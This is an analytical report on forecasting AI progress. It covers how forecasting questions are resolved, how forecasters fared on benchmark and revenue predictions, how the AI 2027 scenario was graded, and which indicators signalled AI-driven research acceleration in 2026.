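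The same author defended reporting the answers as probabilities. The institute used "intersubjective resolution", in which a group's judgement stands in for an objective answer, and this let it reward accurate forecasters. The author accepted that the results should say "best matching" and that the report needed to explain the method more clearly. The institute also thought it useful to ask a stubborn panellist what their peers would conclude.

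By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement. The report now gives the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". Bouchard credits the blogger titotal with helping to get the corrections made.

The correction makes the report accurate, but it can't recover what panellists believed about AI. The institute is right that it could not score a direct question about the scenarios, but it could have asked one anyway and then asked for the probability that "rapid" would get the most votes. The second answer can be scored, and comparing the two would show how far panellists trusted the panel.

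The institute planned to run the panel's monthly surveys through 2028, so it will have to reach the members again for a vote at the end of 2030. If the members who reply are unusually enthusiastic about AI, "rapid" could gain votes for reasons unrelated to AI progress. Manifold's polls could be skewed in the same way.

### Voters with money on the answer

A vote is less trustworthy when voters can profit from it. On Polymarket, anyone can propose a result by putting up a deposit, and the result stands if nobody challenges it. If a dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those with a larger stake have more votes. This arrangement doesn't prevent people from voting on markets they have bet on.

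*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes the best-known dispute, over a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. Its trading volume exceeded $200 million. Zelenskyy then appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, without a tie. The vote was No, and angry traders complained that a few large holders had too much power. UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

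Concentrated voting is a more general problem. According to a May 2026 *Wall Street Journal* investigation cited by The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. A handful of people with bets on the result could therefore decide it, though the finding doesn't prove that they voted dishonestly. People can disagree about whether AI is "improving itself", just as they can about what counts as a suit, so a question like that needs resolvers who have disclosed their bets and agreed not to trade.

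People inside AI companies have a different advantage, because they may know the answer early or be able to change it. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that several accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Their owners may just have guessed well. But when a question depends on a company's announcement, the company's staff can bet on something they control, and a large enough market might tempt someone to move the date.

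### Language models as writers and resolvers

An AI system need not have a financial stake in the answer, and it can settle thousands of questions in the time a council needs for one. Bosse and colleagues tested this in a January 2026 paper. Their system began with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. An AI agent with web access turned each text into up to seven rough questions, and another agent added precise criteria, which produced 14,073 drafts.

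Other agents then checked each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could find the answer. Only drafts with the top mark on all three passed. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,499 questions, with deadlines in the last eleven weeks of 2025.

Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro separately looked for the answer to each question. Their answers differed on 131 questions, which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then checked further.

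A human forecaster carefully resolved a random 100 of the questions. Three should have been annulled, so the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound. The system had resolved four incorrectly, which gives an estimated accuracy of about 95%. Because the sample was small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 10%. A separate group of forecasters rejected 8% of a sample of 149 questions as ambiguous or flawed and found another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

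The 96% compares well with Metaculus, which has annulled about 8% of its questions, but the system could discard nine in ten drafts and keep the ones that were easiest to settle. Someone who wants to know about an intelligence explosion has to ask about it even if the question is hard to settle.

The measured rates probably wouldn't carry over to contested AI questions. The test questions covered twelve topics, including court cases, hurricanes and diplomacy, but not AI. They ran for weeks, and their answers were usually on the public web. A question about AI research inside Anthropic might run for years and have no public answer.

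The handling of annulments is the most worrying result. The system recognised only one of the three questions that should have been annulled, and the Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any of the 1,499. If 30% of a set of contested AI questions should be annulled and the system again catches a third of them, it would give a false Yes or No to 20% of the set, before any other mistakes. Three cases are far too few to establish the catch rate, but the direction of the error is plausible, because an agent told to find an answer will usually find something.

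Wen and colleagues tested five models on harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket markets, and told them to use only information from before the final decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the official outcome in 90% of the markets, and the worst agreed in 71%. These rates don't exactly measure accuracy, because the token holders may sometimes have been wrong. Consistency doesn't guarantee agreement or accuracy either. Qwen Max gave the same answer on all three attempts in 96% of markets but agreed with the official outcome in only 89%.

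The models were much worse at predicting which markets would end in a dispute. Given only the rules, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting reports, not from unclear wording. The suit market suggests that these causes are hard to separate, because "suit" seems clear until someone wears a borderline outfit. It is therefore still worth looking for awkward cases in advance.

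These tests used models from 2025, and current ones are much more capable. They should be better at tasks the agents in the January paper struggled with, such as searching an official database or proving that something obscure had not happened. But better search won't uncover a company's private data or clarify a vague word. Forecasters on Metaculus (2023) gave a 70% chance that AI would be resolving the site's yes-or-no questions by 2030.

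A writer who wants to use an AI resolver should publish the prompt and let forecasters test it on invented outcomes before the question opens. This would expose many disagreements early, and a human council would not have the patience for so many tests. The criteria also need a rule for replacing the model, because its developer may have retired it by the deadline. Several copies of one model are not independent judges. In the January paper, the two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on 100 or more. For a question about Anthropic's progress, it would be wise to include models from companies other than Anthropic and its closest rivals, and to allow appeals to a human in close cases.

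### Long waits and worthless payoffs

Even an impartial resolver can't make people care about a distant reward. Open Philanthropy (2023) reports that of 111 AI questions it commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Forecasters had learned nothing about their accuracy from the other 42. Forecasters may also wait years and never receive a score. For example, Metaculus annulled a question on when AI would become better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, after 185 people had answered it.

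Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, points out that slow feedback can reward bad forecasting. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 0% gets a perfect Brier score until it happens, while one who correctly says 2% loses 0.0004 a year. After 49 years without a disaster, the better forecaster is behind by about 0.02. If the disaster happens in year 50, they gain about 0.04 and finish ahead, but people may have stopped listening to them by then.

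Money creates further distortions. Suppose a trader sees a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2030 and thinks a dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to them afterwards, because everyone would be rich or money would no longer matter. A share that pays $1 if the explosion happens is then worth buying only below about 8 cents:

highest price = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

A reader who takes the price as a probability would think this trader nearly four times as sceptical as they are.

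Waiting can push the price the other way. Suppose a trader is 95% sure that there will be no explosion within five years and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. If the market pays no interest, a No share that pays $1 if it wins is worth about 74 cents to them today. They would have no reason to correct a price that implied a 20% chance of an explosion, since No would cost 80 cents. It is therefore hard to know whether to adjust a long-range price up or down.

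One remedy is for the sceptic to pay the believer now and the believer to repay a larger sum if the deadline passes without an explosion. The believer can enjoy the money while it is still worth something, but the sceptic has to trust them to repay it. Another is to ask what some other group will forecast in a year. This can be scored quickly, but it adds a layer because people have to forecast a forecast, and the LEAP question shows how easily people lose track of such layers.

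### Which of Sempere's hurdles remain

Some of the obstacles on Sempere's list have shrunk since 2023. He wanted much more systematic data on AI, and Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons now provide some of it, though companies still keep the most useful records internal. He complained that AI questions, such as one on how many language-processing papers would appear by 2030, had little connection to decisions. Questions about the thresholds in companies' safety policies bear much more directly on decisions. He also worried that forecasters were mostly hobbyists who spent little time on each question. AI agents can now do a good deal of that research cheaply.

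Imprecise concepts are still a problem. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI", and more have appeared since. Combining several overlapping questions into an index helps, but it costs more and can be dull for forecasters. Sempere also suspected that people who had learned to predict small, slow changes would do badly when technology sped up. Rapid progress on benchmarks has given them a chance to unlearn that habit, but it has not tested whether they can forecast an intelligence explosion.

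Questions about catastrophe and superintelligence still resolve too late to guide most decisions about them. Forecasts can also change what happens. A high estimate of danger may lead a company to slow down, and the estimate then looks wrong.

Perhaps the hardest problem is that something may happen that nobody anticipated. Sempere notes that observers of AI generally failed to foresee the rise of large language models. A dataset chosen in advance is little help in such cases. A council or evaluator can at least recognise that the question no longer fits what happened and annul it, if the criteria allow it.

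## How well forecasters predicted measured AI progress

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an intelligence explosion, but several groups have made short-range forecasts about AI that have since resolved. The accuracy of these forecasts varied a lot by group and subject.

### AI Digest's survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. About half of the survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered OpenAI's risk ratings, revenue and public opinion. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened:

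| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
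| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but the FrontierMath result is less impressive. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after OpenAI had announced o3's score, so most of them had to predict a rise from 24% rather than 2%.

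Among the benchmarks, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny. This lowered an estimate that readers would take to measure capability, not what companies choose to publish. Others stressed how hard the benchmark was and did not extend its recent trend.

The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was too high. Respondents argued that companies train hard for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Both points were reasonable, but the many models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems. For the forecast to be right, a single model would have had to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

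The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's baseline of $4.7 billion, which used an August figure for OpenAI. The true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline, and applying that multiple to the correct baseline would have given $21.8 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the gap, and the rest came from forecasters expecting too little growth.

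Cotra also misread the question at first. It asked for annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue times twelve, but she took it to mean revenue for the whole year. Total revenue for 2025 was very close to her forecast of $17 billion. She doesn't think the misreading explains her error, though, because she had probably just multiplied the baseline by a growth rate.

Respondents did no better than chance on the three OpenAI risk ratings that resolved. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Their Brier score was 0.26, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill. On the weapons question, where their forecast was furthest off, many respondents doubted that a model could invent a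 truly new threat, but a model could also reach the High rating by helping people who have basic training, as GPT-5.2 seemed to do.

Nearly three quarters of these forecasters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The survey shows how well people close to the AI safety community predicted 2025, but it is weak evidence about AI researchers or professional forecasters in general.

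People who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, which helped on some questions and hurt on others. Staff of the AI Futures Project, who are known for short timelines, did well on Cybench and badly on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high. The three who disclosed their names came 10th, 16th and 41st.

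### Experts and superforecasters

Other groups were much too cautious about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that then occurred:

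| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event happening does not prove that a 20% forecast was wrong, since one in five such events should happen. But all four events happened. If they had been independent, the experts' forecasts would have implied a 1 in 500 chance of that, and the superforecasters' forecasts about 1 in 32,000. They were not independent, because better language models drove all four, so it is more accurate to say that both groups made one large mistake about language models.

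General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this. The same people expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Across all 38 questions, experts working in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that extends the current trend and one that assumes no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, but assuming no change would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

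The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, LEAP, made a similar mistake. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, passing the median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 almost immediately. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that when the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them.

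Luck matters a lot with so few problems. A model that could solve 14% of all problems of this kind would solve five or more of a random 15 about 5% of the time. The question counted the best score by any model. If ten such models took the test, the chance that at least one solved five or more would be almost 40%, or less if they tend to solve the same problems. A score of 33% therefore doesn't by itself prove that the experts misjudged what AI could do.

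Later evidence suggests that they did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. On a set of 15 problems, that would be about eight correct, which is very hard to attribute to luck.

### Results so far from 2026

The 2026 edition of AI Digest's survey closed to new forecasts in January, and its questions run to the end of the year. Several LEAP forecasts for the end of 2026 have already been overtaken, according to Todd, who is a member of the panel:

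- Most panellists expected a time horizon of three hours at 80% success. Models reached that in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion. It was already $100 billion by July.
- Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath, which was higher than most. The best score was 94% by September.

AI Digest's respondents had given a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, so they expected more progress in the first year than most of the panel later expected in two. The choice of respondents can evidently matter more than how recent a survey is.

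Most panel members expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. He says his own forecasts were too low partly because he was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued.

Forecasters were even further off on mathematics. A December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

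Sometimes a measure stops being useful before the forecast's deadline. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon at 50% success was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance of exceeding 15 hours. By March she had abandoned this forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and she guesses that the true longest horizon will pass 100 hours by December.

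That guess may be impossible to check. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's question has a precise number and a deadline, but with a test like this one, a resolver can't tell 24 hours from 60. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later LEAP wave in which panellists also forecast METR's time horizon, so their answers will have the same problem.

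### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. It gives many numbers for specific dates, and its authors later checked the ones for 2025.

They expressed the result as a pace, where 100% means that the world was keeping up with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, about six months after publication, so on this measure the world moved at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

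Overall, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The individual results were mixed:

- **SWE-bench Verified** was far behind. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue** was slightly ahead, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.
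- **Time horizon** was either on pace or a third too slow. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, and progress matched the corrected curve but not the one that readers saw.
- **The speed-up of software research from AI** was well behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original one for the beginning of the scenario.

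The 65% average gives each category equal weight, which the authors preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Weighting each prediction equally gives 75%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It found the scenario only about a month ahead of reality, but noted that the early predictions were the easiest to verify.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the project had also dropped its old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly. Changing the list of predictions can raise the calculated pace even if progress doesn't speed up.

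Extending the 65% pace into the future assumes that it applies to every stage. The scenario's one-year transition from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. But the predictions for 2025 mostly concerned ordinary growth in benchmarks, money and chips, whereas the events of 2027 depend on AI accelerating its own development. Only the speed-up of research bore directly on this, and it soon differed greatly from the other measures.

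### A forecast with less than a 4% chance

In August 2026 the project also updated its model of when AI will automate coding and research. The team felt somewhat more confident than before because three ways of estimating the date of automated coding gave similar answers. Three months later they used METR's assessment of Anthropic to infer that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that even the most aggressive of their August distributions, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November a less than 4% chance. They also calculated that this speed-up put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in August they had judged research speed-up to be well behind it.

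Kokotajlo's August inputs show how the forecast came out so low. He estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast at coding, and that the gain (the uplift minus 1) would double every five months. Three months later the coding uplift would be

1 + (2 − 1) × 2^(3/5) ≈ 2.5

With Redwood Research's weights for labour, compute and software, making AI progress 1.7 times faster requires an uplift of about 3.7 across all research labour. The project's model uses different weights, but a median uplift of 2.5 for coding alone was clearly well below what that speedup would require.

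Higher figures were available from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which put the coding uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April. After a correction for an unusually strong model, these figures implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Growth at that rate from April gives an uplift of 13 by November, close to the 12 that staff informally reported. Kokotajlo had discounted the surveys because employees probably overestimate their own gains, and because a METR study had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low. He also deferred to colleagues who expected slower growth.

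Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have listened to the companies months earlier. If METR's estimate is right, the discount was too large. Still, the later staff reports would have any bias that the earlier surveys had, so their agreement with the extrapolation doesn't show that people became 12 or 13 times as productive.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's inputs and its structure. One of their leading candidates is how the model treats coding when AI is close to automating it completely, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. This candidate is consistent with a change the AI Futures Project made when it rebuilt the model in December 2025. It reduced the speed-up that AI provides before coding is fully automated, which was a significant reason the new forecast put automated coding three to five years later than the old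 one.

The inputs were also out of date. Co-author Brendan Halstead had warned in August that the figures for computing power dated from December and that his expectations for spending on AI had risen since. He also mentioned rumours of unused potential in pretraining that might lift progress above its trend in 2026. If this happened, the model underestimated AI progress in general more than AI's contribution to it, and some of the 1.7 should not be credited to AI.

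The forecast may also have been better than it looks, because 1.7 is an inference and not a measurement. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Coding agents were too weak then to explain that, and the usual explanation is that OpenAI had learned to train models to reason. Anthropic's models show one similar jump, in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from training models to reason later than OpenAI did.

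This is a serious alternative, because it explains why the best models overall have not sped up twice. It assumes that Anthropic trained its models to reason at full scale only in late 2025, and it leaves out what METR learned from interviews and internal data. But it would matter even if it explained only part of the acceleration. If AI accounted for 40% of Anthropic's acceleration instead of the 80% METR guessed, AI's contribution would be about 1.36, and the forecast would have been much less wrong.

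A result with a probability of 4% can also just be bad luck, though a forecaster would be unwise to assume so. Suppose the authors had thought in August that there was a 10% chance that their model was badly wrong, and that a better one would have given the November result even odds. After seeing the result, the chance that their model was wrong should be

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 58%

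This assumes that the result is real. Someone who takes nostalgebraist's explanation seriously should change their mind less.

The miss was the second time in 2026 that the group found its forecasts of AI progress too slow. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates for automated coding roughly a year and a half earlier because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

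### From benchmarks to an intelligence explosion

For questions about benchmarks a year ahead, these records support starting from the recent trend and being suspicious of a panel median well below it. They are much weaker evidence about who is right on an intelligence explosion. One reason, according to Epoch AI, is that people with long timelines need not expect slow progress on benchmarks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, disagree by decades about when AI will match people at everything. A crucial part of their disagreement is whether high benchmark scores mean that AI is close to that point, so both could correctly forecast the same score and keep their views.

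The 2022 tournament provides a more direct test. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, including risks from AI, and the most accurate forecasters disagreed about those risks. The test is limited because the questions also covered climate technology and weapons, but there is no better one yet. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

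Benchmarks also leave out much of what an intelligence explosion would require. RE-Bench is meant to track AI research, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while a real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies may define tasks and success differently from METR, so the exact ratios mean little. But with a gap that large, a forecaster could predict every benchmark correctly and still badly misjudge how much research AI can do.

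Finally, a good record on benchmarks may reflect skill at extending trends rather than at foreseeing a break from them. In 2025 and 2026, forecasters usually did well if they extended the recent trend and badly if they expected it to slow down. An intelligence explosion would be a sharp departure from that trend, so someone who always extends trends would have an excellent record until it began. The August forecast of AI's effect on its own development was a closer test of whether people can foresee such a departure than any benchmark question. Even the group that had thought most about the subject gave less than a 1 in 25 chance to the result that the group later inferred.

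## Which indicators gave early warning

AI sped up Anthropic's research sooner than most forecasters expected. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several measurements had already changed by that spring, but some of them would have changed in much the same way without help from AI.

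### How much a reading should change a forecast

An indicator is informative if its reading would probably be different in a world without the thing it is meant to detect. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = probability of the reading if AI-driven acceleration is under way / probability of the reading if it is not

Here, "AI-driven acceleration" means that AI's contribution alone makes progress at least 1.5 times as fast. Forecasters update by multiplying their prior odds by the likelihood ratio for an indicator reading. A reading with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks.

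Suppose that at the end of 2025 a reader gives a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that such an acceleration is under way at Anthropic, and the company's scores on a capability index then start rising twice as fast. A doubling like this is likely if AI is speeding up research, say 75%, but it can also happen for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. One such doubling in about four years suggests a chance of roughly 25% in any given year. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which raises the odds to 3 to 4 and the probability from 20% to 43%. If the scores had kept to their old pace, the ratio would have been one third and the probability would have fallen to about 8%.

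One doubling in four years is weak evidence for the 25% figure. If the figure were 10%, the ratio would be 7.5 and the reader's final probability would be 65%.

Multiplying the ratios of several indicators is valid only if the readings are independent. Three independent readings with a ratio of 3 each would take the same reader from 20% to 87%. But a single large model can raise benchmark scores, revenue and staff enthusiasm in the same month, and then the three readings together provide little more evidence than one.

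Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, so it helps to ask whether each indicator moved early, whether it was public, and whether something else could have moved it. An indicator that moved late or stayed inside the company could not have warned outsiders. Other possible causes raise the chance of seeing the same reading without an acceleration, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

Whether a signal was early depends on when AI began to speed up progress. METR found faster progress from October 2025 but thought that factors other than AI played a large part in it at first. In one version of the model they ran in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast by November. If that is roughly right, most of AI's effect arrived between spring and autumn 2026. A signal in the spring would then have given several months'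 notice, while a signal in late 2025 may have been a response to something else.

### RE-Bench and other tests that ran out

AI systems passed the human expert baseline on RE-Bench during 2025, as AI Digest's respondents had predicted. The result was weak evidence of an acceleration because people expected it with or without one. The forecasters in METR's pilot survey had said this in advance.

Failure would have been much more informative than passing. Suppose AI had a 99% chance of passing by 2026 if it was speeding up research and an 80% chance otherwise. Passing would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 and raise a 20% forecast that it was to 24%. Failing would have a ratio of 0.05 and lower the forecast to about 1%. Tests like this are good for ruling out an acceleration only while models still fail them.

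Anthropic's tests of AI research ability came close to saturation early in 2026, meaning that scores could hardly rise further. A thread quoted by wunan, a LessWrong user, pointed out that the company's latest system card described all the tests this way. The thread's author concluded that Anthropic had very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration. That was a fair reading, but it gives no reason to expect such an acceleration.

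### METR's time horizon

The time horizon had given an earlier signal. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in its growth to October 2024, which again fits the arrival of reasoning models.

In early 2026 the readings were ambiguous. METR had added longer tasks because most of its original ones took people eight hours or less, but its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described the expanded set as nearly saturated. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was slightly above the trend at 50% success, though well within the margin of error, and on the trend or slightly below it at 80%. A reader would have concluded that progress was fast but no faster than before.

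Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. From its scores on other benchmarks, Todd estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success, but the longest task in METR's set took only 30 hours. He also estimated a horizon of about six hours at 80% success, which would have been six months of progress in two months. METR's tasks were now too short to measure the best model's horizon at 50% success, just when an acceleration had become plausible.

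Even within its range, the time horizon can grow faster or slower without any change in the pace of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

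Progress will appear to accelerate and then slow down as models pass through that easy stretch. According to Todd, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about one hour at 80% success, so it had only just left the stretch. Its unremarkable result at 80% might have hidden some real acceleration.

### The slope of the ECI

Whether the ECI gave early warning depended on which company's models a reader followed. Epoch AI describes the best score from any company as rising in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year, so someone watching only that score in the summer of 2026 would have seen no change in the trend.

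The individual scores fit a mild acceleration about as well. The record rose by 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025, and by 18.2 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second rate is 1.4 times the first, which matches METR's later figure for all developers. But no model had beaten Fable 5 by the end of July, and extending the second period to that date lowers its rate to 15.0 points a year, or 1.2 times the first.

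Anthropic's own models tell a different story. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the company's best score rose by 12.9 points a year. These are the rates since then, worked out from Epoch AI's scores:

| Date | Anthropic model | ECI | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Multiple of earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
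| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 | 162.5 | 22.4 | 1.7 |

A reader who made this calculation in February would have had an unreliable warning nine months before METR published. Given the margins of error on both scores, the February rate could have been anywhere from about 17 to 29 points a year, and by April the apparent acceleration had mostly gone. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as it adds results, so the figures available at the time would have differed slightly. The list doesn't include Mythos Preview, which was not on general release.

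According to Todd, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on the AECI, which Anthropic reports in its system cards. But outside estimates put the model on trend on Epoch AI's scale. Todd suspected that the AECI gives more weight to coding and multi-step tasks, and he thought it the better indicator to watch because those skills matter most for AI research.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump. Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. The company might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. The model might have learned general skills that carry over to much longer tasks. Or AI might already have been making Anthropic's researchers far more productive. He found the fluke and the extra compute most plausible. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human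 research.

Later internal models made a fluke seem less likely. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump at Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, though smaller than METR's estimate of 1.9 times.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to identify from an index. nostalgebraist, who suspects that reasoning training caused it, notes that the change in Anthropic's slope is visible even in the ordinary ECI, without any internal models. Epoch AI adds that the acceleration of 2024 was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which lets companies train models very effectively. A doubled slope is good evidence that models are improving faster on such tasks, but much weaker evidence that AI is causing the faster improvement.

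### Revenue and spending

Todd likes revenue as an indicator because customers keep paying only if AI is useful to them, which makes revenue hard to game. Excluding Google, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold.

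This was early and public, and it looks like an acceleration, though total revenue can grow faster even when no single company's growth speeds up. Suppose one company has revenue of $5 billion that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of $1 billion that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 4.6-fold in the first year and 5.9-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd recognised this and suggested watching whether Anthropic kept its pace after overtaking OpenAI.

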